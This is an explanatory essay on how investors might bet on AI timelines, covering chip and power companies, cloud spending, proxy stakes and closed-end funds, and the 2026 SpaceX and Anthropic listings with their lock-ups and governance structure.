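Manufacturers such as TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, are better protected, because a new factory takes years to build even if AI can design it in a day. This could keep their profits high until robots can build factories quickly. Memory makers such as Micron also own expensive factories, but their customers can switch suppliers more easily, so prices fall fast when the industry builds too much capacity. If a memory maker has $100 of sales and $60 of costs that it can't cut, a 30% drop in prices reduces its profit from $40 to $10.

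Cheaper computing could hurt all of these companies or help them. If engineers found a way to run the same AI on a tenth of the chips, chip sales would fall unless people used AI at least ten times as much. Use has recently grown by more than that on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hundreds of AI models. According to data in Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, OpenRouter processed 21 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) in September 2025 and 483 trillion in the first 27 days of September 2026. But OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and some of its growth may come from customers who used to buy elsewhere.

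### Power and data centres

Data centres need electricity, land, permits and grid connections, all of which could stay scarce even if AI makes skilled work almost free. Politics could make them scarcer. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) reported that share prices plunged on November 5, 2026, because investors feared that the Democrats' gains in Congress would slow data centre construction. Limits on new data centres would hurt chip sellers but could help the owners of existing data centres, who would face less competition.

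Electricity suppliers may gain less from a shortage than their shareholders hope, because regulators often cap what they can charge. New technology could also end the shortage. SpaceX, for example, aims to launch 100 gigawatts of AI computing capacity into orbit each year.

Owners of data centres also face the risk that a rival will later build the same capacity for less. Wachter and Wachter cite estimates of $10 billion to $40 billion for each gigawatt. A company that has paid $40 billion for a gigawatt needs $4 billion a year to earn 10%, while a rival that builds it for $10 billion needs only $1 billion and can charge much less. Long contracts protect the first company only while its customers can afford to honour them.

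### Cloud companies

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle pay for most of this construction. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' combined capital spending at $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Company forecasts and analysts' estimates imply $755 billion in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) gives a simple test of whether such spending pays. Each year, a company's AI revenue has to be at least

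*C*/*L* + running costs + *rK*

where *C* is the amount spent on equipment, *L* is the number of years the equipment lasts, *K* is the capital invested and *r* is the return investors require. Suppose all of the $755 billion goes into equipment that lasts four years, and investors want 15% a year. The five companies then need about $302 billion of extra annual revenue before they pay for power or staff. If the equipment becomes obsolete after three years, they need $365 billion.

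By comparison, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The cloud companies have many other customers and also use AI to improve their own products. But they fund some of the demand themselves. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how a cloud company may invest in an AI lab that then spends the money on the same company's computers.

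Cloud profits will last only if computing capacity stays scarce. If AI did most of the world's work, the owners of the computers it runs on could charge a great deal for their use. But five companies are each spending hundreds of billions, which may end the shortage. They may also keep spending after it stops being profitable, because a company that stops could lose its customers to the others. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, warns that if demand slows, firms could be left with assets worth less than they cost.

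### Companies that use AI

Companies outside the technology industry can benefit from AI without building anything. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) notes that many large companies buy AI over the internet, so an investor can't tell from their capital spending how much AI they use.

Companies that use AI may end up passing the savings on to their customers. Suppose a company provides a service for $100 that costs it $90, and AI cuts the cost to $60. If its rivals can't use AI, the company can keep its price and earn $40 instead of $10. If its rivals all buy the same AI, competition may push the price down to about $67. The company would still have a 10% margin, but it would earn less than $7 on each sale, so its total profit would fall unless customers bought at least 50% more.

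A company does better if it controls something AI can't replace. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) compares production to a chain in which the remaining human tasks are weak links that hold back growth until AI automates most of them. Owners of a busy port or a copper mine could charge more as other goods and services got cheaper. Such companies are unusual bets on AI, and their share prices also depend on ordinary changes in trade and construction.

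### Shorting the companies AI displaces

An investor could also short companies whose products AI can replace. There is some evidence that their shares react to AI news. Borri and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Green, Li and Papanikolaou, who found that companies whose products are easier to deliver digitally underperformed around the launch of Cowork Plugins, a set of add-ons for Anthropic's office-work agent.

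Job cuts are a poor guide to which shares to short. Borri and colleagues measured how closely each company's share price moved with weekly growth in the use of AI agents. Companies whose shares tended to do better when agent use grew faster later advertised fewer jobs. A one-standard-deviation increase in this exposure predicted about 2% slower growth in job adverts over the next six months. A company that needs fewer workers because agents do the work may be saving money, which benefits its shareholders.

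A short seller can lose money even on a company that eventually fails. Its profits may rise for several years while it uses AI to cut costs, or a larger company may buy it at a high price. A general rise in share prices can also lift its shares. To reduce this last risk, an investor might short $10,000 of a software company's shares and buy $10,000 of a chip maker's. If higher interest rates pull both down by 20%, the gain on the short cancels the loss on the chip maker. But if investors lose faith in AI, the chip maker may fall by 15% while the software company recovers by 10%, and the investor loses $2,500.

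### What share prices reveal about timelines

In an appendix to *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that it is futile to infer AI timelines from share prices, partly because faster growth pushes prices both up and down. If they are right, high prices for AI shares don't show that investors expect transformative AI.

Suppose a company will pay its shareholders $100 in ten years and nothing else. At a real interest rate of 3%, its shares are worth $74. If investors learn that AI will triple the payment to $300, but that the boom will push the interest rate up to 13%, the shares are worth $88. If investors also see a 20% chance that AI kills everyone before the payment, the value drops to $71, slightly less than when nobody expected AI. With the same 20% risk but an interest rate of only 8%, the value is $111. An outsider can therefore infer very little from the price about when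 investors expect AI.

For the whole market, the effect of growth on share prices depends on *σ*, the preference parameter in the interest-rate formula. If dividends grow at the same rate *g* as the economy and there is no risk, a share's price divided by its annual dividend is 1/(*ρ* + (*σ* − 1)*g*), where *ρ* is the impatience rate, set at 4% in the table.

| *σ* | Price-dividend ratio at 2% growth | Price-dividend ratio at 6% growth |
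|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 100 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 |

Economists disagree about the right value of *σ*, so they can't even agree whether faster growth should raise share prices or lower them. (The appendix makes the same point but states the condition backwards.)

Chow and colleagues also point out that AI companies may not keep their profits, since they may have promised to share them or a government may seize them. If private labs earn most of the money, stock indexes may barely move.

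A commenter on the appendix agrees with most of this but thinks the conclusion goes too far. Higher interest rates should affect most shares, so an investor can compare chip makers' shares with the rest of the market. If chip makers rise much faster, investors probably expect AI to make them unusually profitable. The commenter noted that Nvidia had gained about 161% in less than a year. Another reply, under the blog post *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?*, argues that if investors believed AI was about to take off quickly, the consequences would be so enormous that prices would react strongly somehow.

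The relative price of chip shares is better evidence than the level of the whole market, but it still doesn't show when investors expect transformative AI. They might pay twice as much for a chip maker because they expect transformative AI in 2030, or because they expect ten good years of ordinary AI.

### Paying extra for protection

AI shares may also be expensive because people who fear losing their income to AI want to own something that would gain value if that happened. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, sets out this idea in *Hedging the Singularity*. The best protection would be a stake in whichever private companies end up with the wealth, but ordinary investors can't buy founders' shares or shares in companies that don't exist yet. They buy shares in listed AI companies instead, which pushes up the price.

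Chen (2026) models a small chance each year of a "singularity" that makes the economy 50% larger but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household with 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of what it had before. Chen assumes that people dislike risk much more than under logarithmic utility, so a dollar is worth 1/0.75⁴, or about 3.2 times as much to the household after a singularity. Dividends from AI companies also grow to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%, so AI shares pay the most when the household most needs money.

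| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | Price-dividend ratio of AI shares | Price-dividend ratio of other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

At a 1% yearly chance, investors pay twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. Almost all of this gap comes from fear of losing income. If the household could completely protect its share of the economy, the same assumptions would give price-to-dividend ratios of about 9.1 for AI stocks and 8.8 for other stocks. A risk of extinction narrows the gap because owning stocks can't protect anyone from extinction.

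Chen gave AI agents a short outline and 25 tests for the paper to pass, and they wrote the body. Chen picked the best of five drafts for them to revise, corrected a few errors by hand and wrote the preface. In the preface, Chen admits that a proposition about when people would block AI development is wrong as written. The price calculations don't depend on that proposition, and the stated assumptions produce the ratios of 26.5 and 13.3.

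In the model, AI shares can also be a good hedge but a poor bet. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, the model's figures imply that AI shares return about 5.8% in a year without one, while other shares return 9.7%. If a singularity happens, AI shares gain about 150% and other shares about 30%. On average, AI shares earn 7.3% a year and the others earn 9.9%. A worried household accepts the lower return in exchange for insurance against a singularity.

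To profit from AI, an investor has to believe in it much more strongly than the market does. In this example, AI shares have the higher expected return only if the chance of a singularity is above about 3% a year, or roughly 27% within ten years. That is three times the 1% a year implied by the share price. AI shares are still the better choice for someone who sees a 50% chance within five years, but someone who puts the chance at 2% a year would do better to buy other shares, despite being twice as confident as the market.

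The model is too simple to show how large the effect really is. It has only one kind of household, and the result depends heavily on how much that household dislikes risk. Anthropic's stock market listing should weaken the effect a little, since people can now buy shares in what was one of the most important private labs.

### How much is already in the price

Wachter and Wachter try to work out what five big technology companies expect from their AI spending. They assume AI equipment lasts four years, so the $155 billion the companies spent in 2022 would maintain a stock of equipment worth $620 billion. The same companies are on course to spend about $2.45 trillion from 2024 to 2027. For that spending to break even, the productivity of the AI part of the economy must have risen by a factor of about 2.7.

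That single jump would add about 5 percentage points to economic output by 2030. In the paper's scenario with two more jumps of the same size, output grows by an extra 58 percentage points by 2030 and AI makes up 39% of the economy. But Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of a new jump in each of two years, because that represents the most uncertainty. The spending is therefore evidence that companies expect a useful technology, but much weaker evidence that they expect a transformed economy.

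The companies may also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter compare the AI boom to the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. The telecommunications boom used about 1.5% of US output at its peak, compared with 2.4% for AI in 2026. Companies can overspend without being too optimistic about AI if each expects to win a market that only one can win.

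Share prices imply faster growth for longer. In May 2026 the S&P 500 had a dividend yield of 1.06%. If investors want a real return of about 8% a year, dividends have to grow by about 7% a year to provide the rest. Wachter and Wachter calculate that growth that fast would require a 4% chance each year, after 2030, of another 2.7-fold jump in AI productivity.

This estimate depends on the return investors require. If they accept a real return of 6%, dividends need to grow by only 5%, and the implied chance drops to about 3%. Dividends also leave out the money companies spend buying back their own shares. Nvidia earned $2.70 a share in its latest quarter and pays a quarterly dividend of only 25 cents, but it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in total, mostly through buybacks. With buybacks included, investors already receive more cash than the dividend yield shows, so prices imply less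 growth.

A high price can make a share a bad investment even if the company does well. Suppose a company earns $10 a share, and its shares trade at $400 because investors expect it to earn $20 a share next year and to trade at 20 times earnings then. If it earns $15 a share instead, its profit has grown by 50%, but at 20 times earnings each share is worth only $300.

Nvidia may be close to this position. Its revenue doubled in a year, and it forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, 12% more than in the last one. But the coming quarter has an extra week, and Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72%, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Revenue per week would therefore grow by only about 4%, and gross profit per week would hardly change. Companies often forecast cautiously, so the actual figures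 may be better. Nvidia has also promised to buy $390 billion of supplies, up from $279 billion, which will be a heavy burden if demand weakens.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

AI shares began to fall in October 2026. On October 15, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell to near a one-month low because investors feared that rising interest rates would hurt AI investment, according to CNA's *Nasdaq slides to near one-month low as AI rout deepens* (2026). It lost another 2.58% on October 22, its worst day since June. The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* (2026) attributes the drop to worries about the cost of data centres. The market fell again on October 30 because of concerns about AI.

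The largest fall came after the midterm elections. On November 5 the Nasdaq fell 5.52%, Nvidia fell 9.26%, and AMD and Micron each fell more than 17%, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026). The day before, the whole market had its best day in three months. By November 19 the S&P 500 was 8.2% below its October record, according to the Associated Press report *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (ABC News, 2026).

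AI shares then recovered some of their losses, and the last week of November was Wall Street's best in more than a year. But the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 both still looked likely to have their weakest November in 18 years, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). On December 4 Nvidia fell another 7.81% after news that it would probably miss the deadline for its quarterly report. OpenAI's revenue was also reportedly nearly 20% below its target.

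AI itself didn't slow down in these months. In November the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier because of faster progress. Agents' share of the tokens on OpenRouter had risen from 8.5% to 76.8% in the year to September. Investors mostly sold because of interest rates, construction costs and politics. The weak response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, had more to do with AI, but it concerned one company's sales.

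Someone who owned AI shares and shorted bonds could have lost money on both. When AI shares fell on December 4, investors bought government bonds for safety, and the ten-year yield dropped from 5.08% to 5.02%. A $10,000 short position in ten-year bonds would have lost about $50 that day, while $10,000 of Nvidia shares lost $781.

From the start of 2026 to December 4, the Nasdaq gained about 4%, less than the 4.8% a year that a two-year government bond now pays. An investor who correctly predicted in January how fast AI would improve could easily have earned even less by choosing the wrong company. Shares in Oracle, one of the five biggest spenders on data centres, ended the period at their lowest price in more than three years.

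## Buying a stake in the AI labs

Someone who expects transformative AI soon might most want to own shares in the companies trying to build it. Until June 2026, that was nearly impossible for ordinary investors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI raised money by selling shares privately to venture capital firms, technology companies and large funds. US rules largely restrict such sales to institutions and "accredited" individuals, who typically need an income above $200,000 a year or a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home. Most people who qualified still couldn't buy, because the labs chose their investors and could stop shareholders from reselling.

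The investors who did get in could make very large profits. Before going bankrupt, the crypto exchange FTX bought roughly 8% of Anthropic. In 2024 FTX's estate sold most of that stake to institutions for $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. At Anthropic's IPO price two years later, 1% of the company was worth about $15 billion.

The table shows how much the three labs' values grew in private deals, going by the labs' announcements and press reports.

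| Lab | Earlier value | Last private value | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $61.5 billion (March 2025) | $965 billion (May 2026) | 16 times |
| OpenAI | $157 billion (October 2024) | $852 billion (March 2026) | 5 times |
| xAI | $24 billion (May 2024) | $250 billion (February 2026, when SpaceX bought it) | 10 times |

Investors gained somewhat less than these figures suggest, because each new valuation includes the money the lab has just raised. Anthropic's May 2026 round raised $65 billion, according to Anthropic (2026), so the older shares accounted for $900 billion of the $965 billion valuation. The previous round, in February, valued the company at $380 billion. Someone who invested then had gained about 137% by May, while the company's valuation had grown by 154%.

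The hedge fund Situational Awareness has a stake in Anthropic, but most people had to look for substitutes. Chen thinks the scarcity of such stakes pushed up the prices of listed AI shares.

### Owning a lab through another company

A proxy stake is indirect ownership of a private AI lab through a listed company or fund that holds part of it. Microsoft was the usual choice for OpenAI, and Amazon or Alphabet for Anthropic. This exposure can be diluted, because the stake may be such a small part of the listed company's value that the lab's success barely affects the share price. An investor can measure this by dividing the value of the stake by the company's market value.

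Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it owned roughly 27% of OpenAI. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, that stake would be worth $230 billion, or about 6% of Microsoft's own value, which ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put at $3.8 trillion in November. The 6% is probably too high, because OpenAI has issued many new shares since October 2025.

If OpenAI doubled in value and nothing else changed, Microsoft's shares should rise by about 6%. If OpenAI's value grew tenfold, they should rise by 54%, while a direct investor in OpenAI would make 900%. An investor who wanted $10,000 of OpenAI would have to buy about $165,000 of Microsoft, most of it a bet on office software and cloud computing. Those businesses might suffer from the same AI progress that made OpenAI valuable.

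Alphabet's stake in Anthropic has the same problem. The State of AI puts Google's reported holding at roughly 14%. Without dilution from later share sales, that would have been worth about $210 billion at the IPO price, which is less than 6% of the value of a company the size of Nvidia. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, though part of this depends on Anthropic reaching certain milestones.

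These stakes can affect reported profits much more than share prices. Augment cites a Fortune report that roughly half of the recent AI profit gains at Amazon and Google came from increases in the paper value of their Anthropic shares. An investor who expects those profits to continue is forecasting Anthropic's valuation, perhaps without realising it.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was a more concentrated bet on OpenAI than Microsoft was, because it is far smaller and owned about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. But SoftBank borrows heavily, which magnifies losses. For example, if a holding company has $200 billion of assets, half of it in one lab, and owes $80 billion, its shareholders lose 42% of their money when the lab loses half its value.

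SoftBank's share price also depends on when OpenAI goes public. It fell in June 2026 on reports that OpenAI might delay its IPO (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). Shareholders lost money even though such a delay is weak evidence about AI timelines.

### Funds, pools and tokens

Some listed funds hold little except private companies, so dilution is less of a problem, but their shares can be overpriced. A closed-end fund has a fixed number of shares, which investors trade among themselves. If many people want a stake in a private company and the fund is one of the few ways to get one, they may pay far more for the fund's shares than its assets are worth.

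Destiny Tech100 is an extreme case. It listed in New York in March 2024 with SpaceX as its largest holding and a small amount of OpenAI. Its assets were worth $4.84 a share at the end of 2023, but in early April its shares briefly traded at about $100, so buyers were paying more than $20 for each dollar of assets. By the summer the share price had dropped by more than 80%, although the companies in the fund hadn't collapsed.

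A premium that large can cancel out even a very large gain in the fund's assets. If the assets had grown tenfold, they would have been worth $48.40 a share. Someone who had paid $100 a share would have lost 52% if the premium had disappeared by then. Even if the shares had traded at double the value of the assets, or $96.80, the buyer would have lost 3%.

In general, if the assets grow by a fraction *g* while the premium goes from *p* to *q*, the investor's return is

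(1 + *g*)(1 + *q*)/(1 + *p*) − 1

An investor who buys a fund at a 50% premium to the value of its assets and sells at no premium needs those assets to grow by 50% to break even. An IPO makes the premium more likely to disappear, since few people will overpay for a fund that holds a company once they can buy the company's shares directly. The investor could therefore correctly predict a lab's success and its IPO and still lose money.

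Other funds avoid the premium by selling and buying back their own shares at the value of their assets. The ARK Venture Fund, which has held stakes in several AI labs, works this way, but it commits to buying back only about 5% of its shares each quarter. If the owners of 20% of the shares ask to sell in the same quarter, each may get only a quarter of the money they ask for. That is a serious drawback for someone who expects to have only months to use their winnings.

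Private investors also pool their money to buy shares from employees or early backers. Fees can take a large part of the profit. Suppose a pool charges 10% at the start and 20% of any gain. An investor who puts in $10,000 has $9,000 of shares. If those shares double to $18,000, the pool takes another $1,800. The investor is left with $16,200, a gain of 62%, while the shares gained 100%.

A buyer may not have a valid claim on the company. In 2025 the broker Robinhood gave some European customers digital tokens tied to OpenAI's value. OpenAI responded that the tokens weren't shares and that it hadn't approved them. It later warned that a stake bought through an investment pool or similar arrangement might be worthless if the arrangement broke its transfer rules.

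### SpaceX and Anthropic go public

xAI was the first big AI lab to reach the stock market, as part of SpaceX, the rocket company that had bought it in February 2026. SpaceX listed on June 12 in an IPO that raised about $75 billion. ABC News reports that SpaceX was worth $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day and about $1.95 trillion by November 19.

SpaceX is still a diluted way to own an AI lab. The February deal valued xAI at $250 billion and the rest of SpaceX at $1 trillion. If xAI still makes up a fifth of the company, doubling xAI's value would add 20% to the share price. The State of AI reports that Anthropic, a rival lab, has also agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through 2029.

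Anthropic's listing gave the public its first chance to buy shares in a leading AI lab with no other large business attached. Anthropic priced the shares at $83 on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, including extra shares for the banks that ran the sale. Seven technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, privately bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. That $26 billion combined is less than 1% of Microsoft's value.

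Anthropic planned to sell up to 20% of its IPO shares to individuals, compared with 5–10% in most IPOs, according to ABC News' *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO* (2026). SpaceX had set aside 30% for individuals, who still wanted more shares than they could get. Anyone who didn't get Anthropic shares at the IPO price of $83 had to buy them on the exchange, where the first trade was at $111.50.

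The table shows how those two groups had done by different dates. The November 20 price comes from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the November 24 low from newsletter writer Parekh's *AI* (2026), and the December price from MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

| Date | Share price | Return for a buyer at $83 | Return for a buyer at $111.50 |
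|---|---|---|---|
| November 19, close | $97.17 | +17% | −13% |
| November 20, close | $88.30 | +6% | −21% |
| November 24, low | $81.91 | −1% | −27% |
| December 3, close | $121.04 | +46% | +9% |

Both groups bought shares in the same company within a day of each other. Most of the difference in their results comes from whether a broker let them buy at the offer price, which has nothing to do with their views on AI.

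News reports also disagree about Anthropic's total value. ABC News' figure of $1.75 trillion at the first day's close implies about 18 billion shares, while MarketWatch's $1.58 trillion on December 3 implies about 13 billion. The smaller count is close to the number of shares after the IPO. The larger one probably includes shares that Anthropic will have to issue to employees and to holders of convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. The larger count is better for judging how much growth is left, because these employees and noteholders will share in any gains. By that count, Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion on December 3.

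### Index funds and lock-ups

Many people will own Anthropic without choosing to, because index funds have to buy shares when it joins the index they follow. Nasdaq recently cut the waiting period for large new companies from three months to 15 trading days. Insiders and early investors have signed lock-up agreements that stop them from selling until certain dates. Joining an index and the end of these lock-ups are the main events that will affect the supply of and demand for Anthropic shares.

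| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 30, 2026, after the close | Joined MSCI's large-company indexes |
| December 11, after the close | Expected to join the Russell 1000 |
| December 15 | Lock-up ends for up to 303 million shares |
| December 21, before the open | Joins the Nasdaq-100 |
| January 5, 2027 | Lock-up ends for up to 303 million shares |
| January 19 and February 2 | Lock-up ends for up to 353 million shares each time |
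| Shortly after the 2026 results | Lock-up ends for another 1.7 billion shares |
| November 2027 | The co-founders' lock-up ends, and the S&P 500's 12-month waiting period is over |

The Russell date comes from Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026), which also quotes an estimate that index funds could buy more than $19 billion of the shares in the first month. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate of more than $12 billion from funds that follow the Nasdaq-100. SpaceX joined that index on July 7, less than a month after its listing.

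The supply could easily exceed this demand. At the December 3 price, the shares leaving lock-up on December 15 alone are worth about $37 billion. By February 2, investors could be free to trade about 2.75 billion shares, more than twice the number sold in the IPO. The owners may not want to sell, though. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) points out that the end of a lock-up doesn't force anyone to sell.

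All these dates are public, so the efficient-market hypothesis implies the price should already reflect them. But while few shares are available, people who think the price is too high may struggle to borrow any to short. The price can then stay above what most investors believe the company is worth until more shares can be traded. Someone with a long timeline could wait for the lock-ups to end, but someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would spend much of the period they want to bet on waiting. Those who waited from November 24 to December 3 missed a rise of 48%.

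A Nasdaq-100 fund gives an investor much less exposure to Anthropic than buying the shares directly. If funds with $800 billion need to buy $12 billion of Anthropic, it would make up about 1.5% of their holdings, so someone with $10,000 in such a fund would own about $150 of Anthropic.

### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI will probably be the next lab to list. It confidentially filed draft IPO documents with the SEC in June 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). According to reports later that month, it might wait until 2027 because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*.

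OpenAI has reportedly fallen short of its revenue target, so its growth may have slowed. It still seems most likely to list in 2027, but a fall in AI shares could easily delay that. Until then, Microsoft and SoftBank shares remain the main way to invest in OpenAI through public markets. Investors no longer need a proxy to own xAI or Anthropic.

### What Anthropic's price assumes

Investors who bought into Anthropic at a $61.5 billion valuation needed it to become a fairly large company to make ten times their money. Someone who buys at $2.2 trillion would need it to reach $22 trillion for the same return, more than four times the value of Apple, the world's most valuable company in November. Anthropic could reach that value if AI takes over most human work, but not just by being an excellent business.

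Anthropic is growing fast. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to Randall (2026), in *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale*. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called a slowdown. The December share price values Anthropic at about 32 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, compared with about 8 times for Nvidia in November.

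Two analysts at the research firm Morningstar estimated before the IPO that the shares were worth $92 each, or $188 if things went very well and $25 if they went badly. Their main estimate assumes that revenue will grow by 47% a year for five years, to almost seven times its starting level. If the good and bad cases were the only possibilities, the current share price of $121 would imply that the good one had a probability of (121 − 25)/(188 − 25), or 59%. The IPO price two weeks earlier implied 36%.

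Neither case describes transformative AI, which could make the shares worth much more than $188. Suppose they would be worth $500 with transformative AI by 2030 and $90 without it. The current price then implies a less than 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, so almost anyone with a short timeline should buy. If competition or taxes kept the shares to $200 even with transformative AI, the implied chance would be 28%.

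Anthropic's spending plans make its shares more sensitive to the pace of AI. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) cites $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure from the October filing. By November the company reported a total of about $900.9 billion in computing commitments and infrastructure agreements, with roughly half expected before the end of 2030. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

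Anthropic can afford this for now. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand when it filed, and the IPO and the private deal raised another $117.6 billion before fees. The $104 billion loss it reported for the first nine months of 2026 came mostly from accounting for its convertible notes, which rose in value as the company did. But if customer demand grew slowly for several years, Anthropic would still have to pay for the computers, and its shareholders could lose most of their money even if AI kept improving quickly by the standards of a few years ago.

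### Founders, trustees and the public benefit

People who buy Anthropic's shares get almost no say in what the company does. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before an IPO, sets out who controls the company instead.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated public purpose is to develop AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. Directors of an ordinary company can also consider these things, but they usually have to justify doing so as good for shareholders.

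The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees, including former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and reports that a fifth seat was empty in October.

The seven co-founders control most other decisions through a single special share. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. It pays nothing, so the founders can give away nearly all their wealth without losing control. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the share follows the public vote. It disappears if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

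The filing warns that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". They couldn't force a sale of the company, for example, or stop one the founders wanted. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. He sees the trust as a sensible governance body rather than one focused on AI safety. If he's right, it would be less likely to halt profitable work over a disputed risk.

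Investors had worried about this structure before the details came out. PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0, but thought the filing could move the score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public-benefit duty might lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

Founder control on its own hasn't been bad for shareholders. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's research on US technology IPOs since 1980. Companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. The gap may only mean that the most promising founders can demand more control. Few of those founders had promised to put humanity's interests alongside their shareholders', so the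 record is a limited guide to Anthropic.

The board decisions that matter most to a timeline bet would come when AI was close to transforming the economy. The board might then limit what Anthropic charges, share its profits widely or refuse to release a dangerous model. Suppose the shares would otherwise be worth $500 at that point, but there is a 20% chance that the board would give up half of this for the public good. The expected value of the shares would then be $450. That 10% loss is significant, but it matters less than whether Anthropic will be the lab that succeeds.

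### Rivals, governments and deliberate delays

Anthropic's business plan is close to a bet on short timelines. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company intends to use AI to improve AI and will lose to its competitors if it can't. Randall reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, leads about a quarter of the company's model research tasks, up from around 1% in March 2026. If this continues, faster AI research should affect Anthropic's value more directly than a chip maker's or a power company's.

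But a feedback loop could also help OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI, and a small lead might grow into a decisive one. Anthropic already struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. Mowshowitz thinks this was partly because customers disliked some of its models.

Suppose one of four labs will rise fivefold in value and the other three will each lose 80%. An investor who puts $10,000 into one lab at random has a 25% chance of ending up with $50,000 and a 75% chance of ending up with $2,000. An investor who divides the money equally ends up with $14,000 for certain. In practice, nobody can buy equal stakes in all four, because OpenAI isn't listed, and DeepMind and xAI are parts of much larger companies.

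Governments can hurt a single lab as well as the whole industry. After a dispute over military uses of Claude, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law. If AI becomes as important as people with short timelines expect, governments will have stronger reasons to control the companies that make it.

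A lab may also slow itself down. In October Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that Anthropic wouldn't hold back its models unless the whole industry did. But on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If revenue were growing by 45% a quarter and the delay pushed all that growth back by six weeks, revenue on any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay. A six-month delay would cut it by about half.

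Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. The shares traded near $91.88 before the market opened on November 30 and rose 32% over the next four trading days. Index funds were buying then, so the rise doesn't show that shareholders liked it. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A longer pause by one lab would cost its shareholders a lot but do little to postpone transformative AI, since the other labs would carry on. Someone who owned only Anthropic could then lose money even if their timeline was correct.

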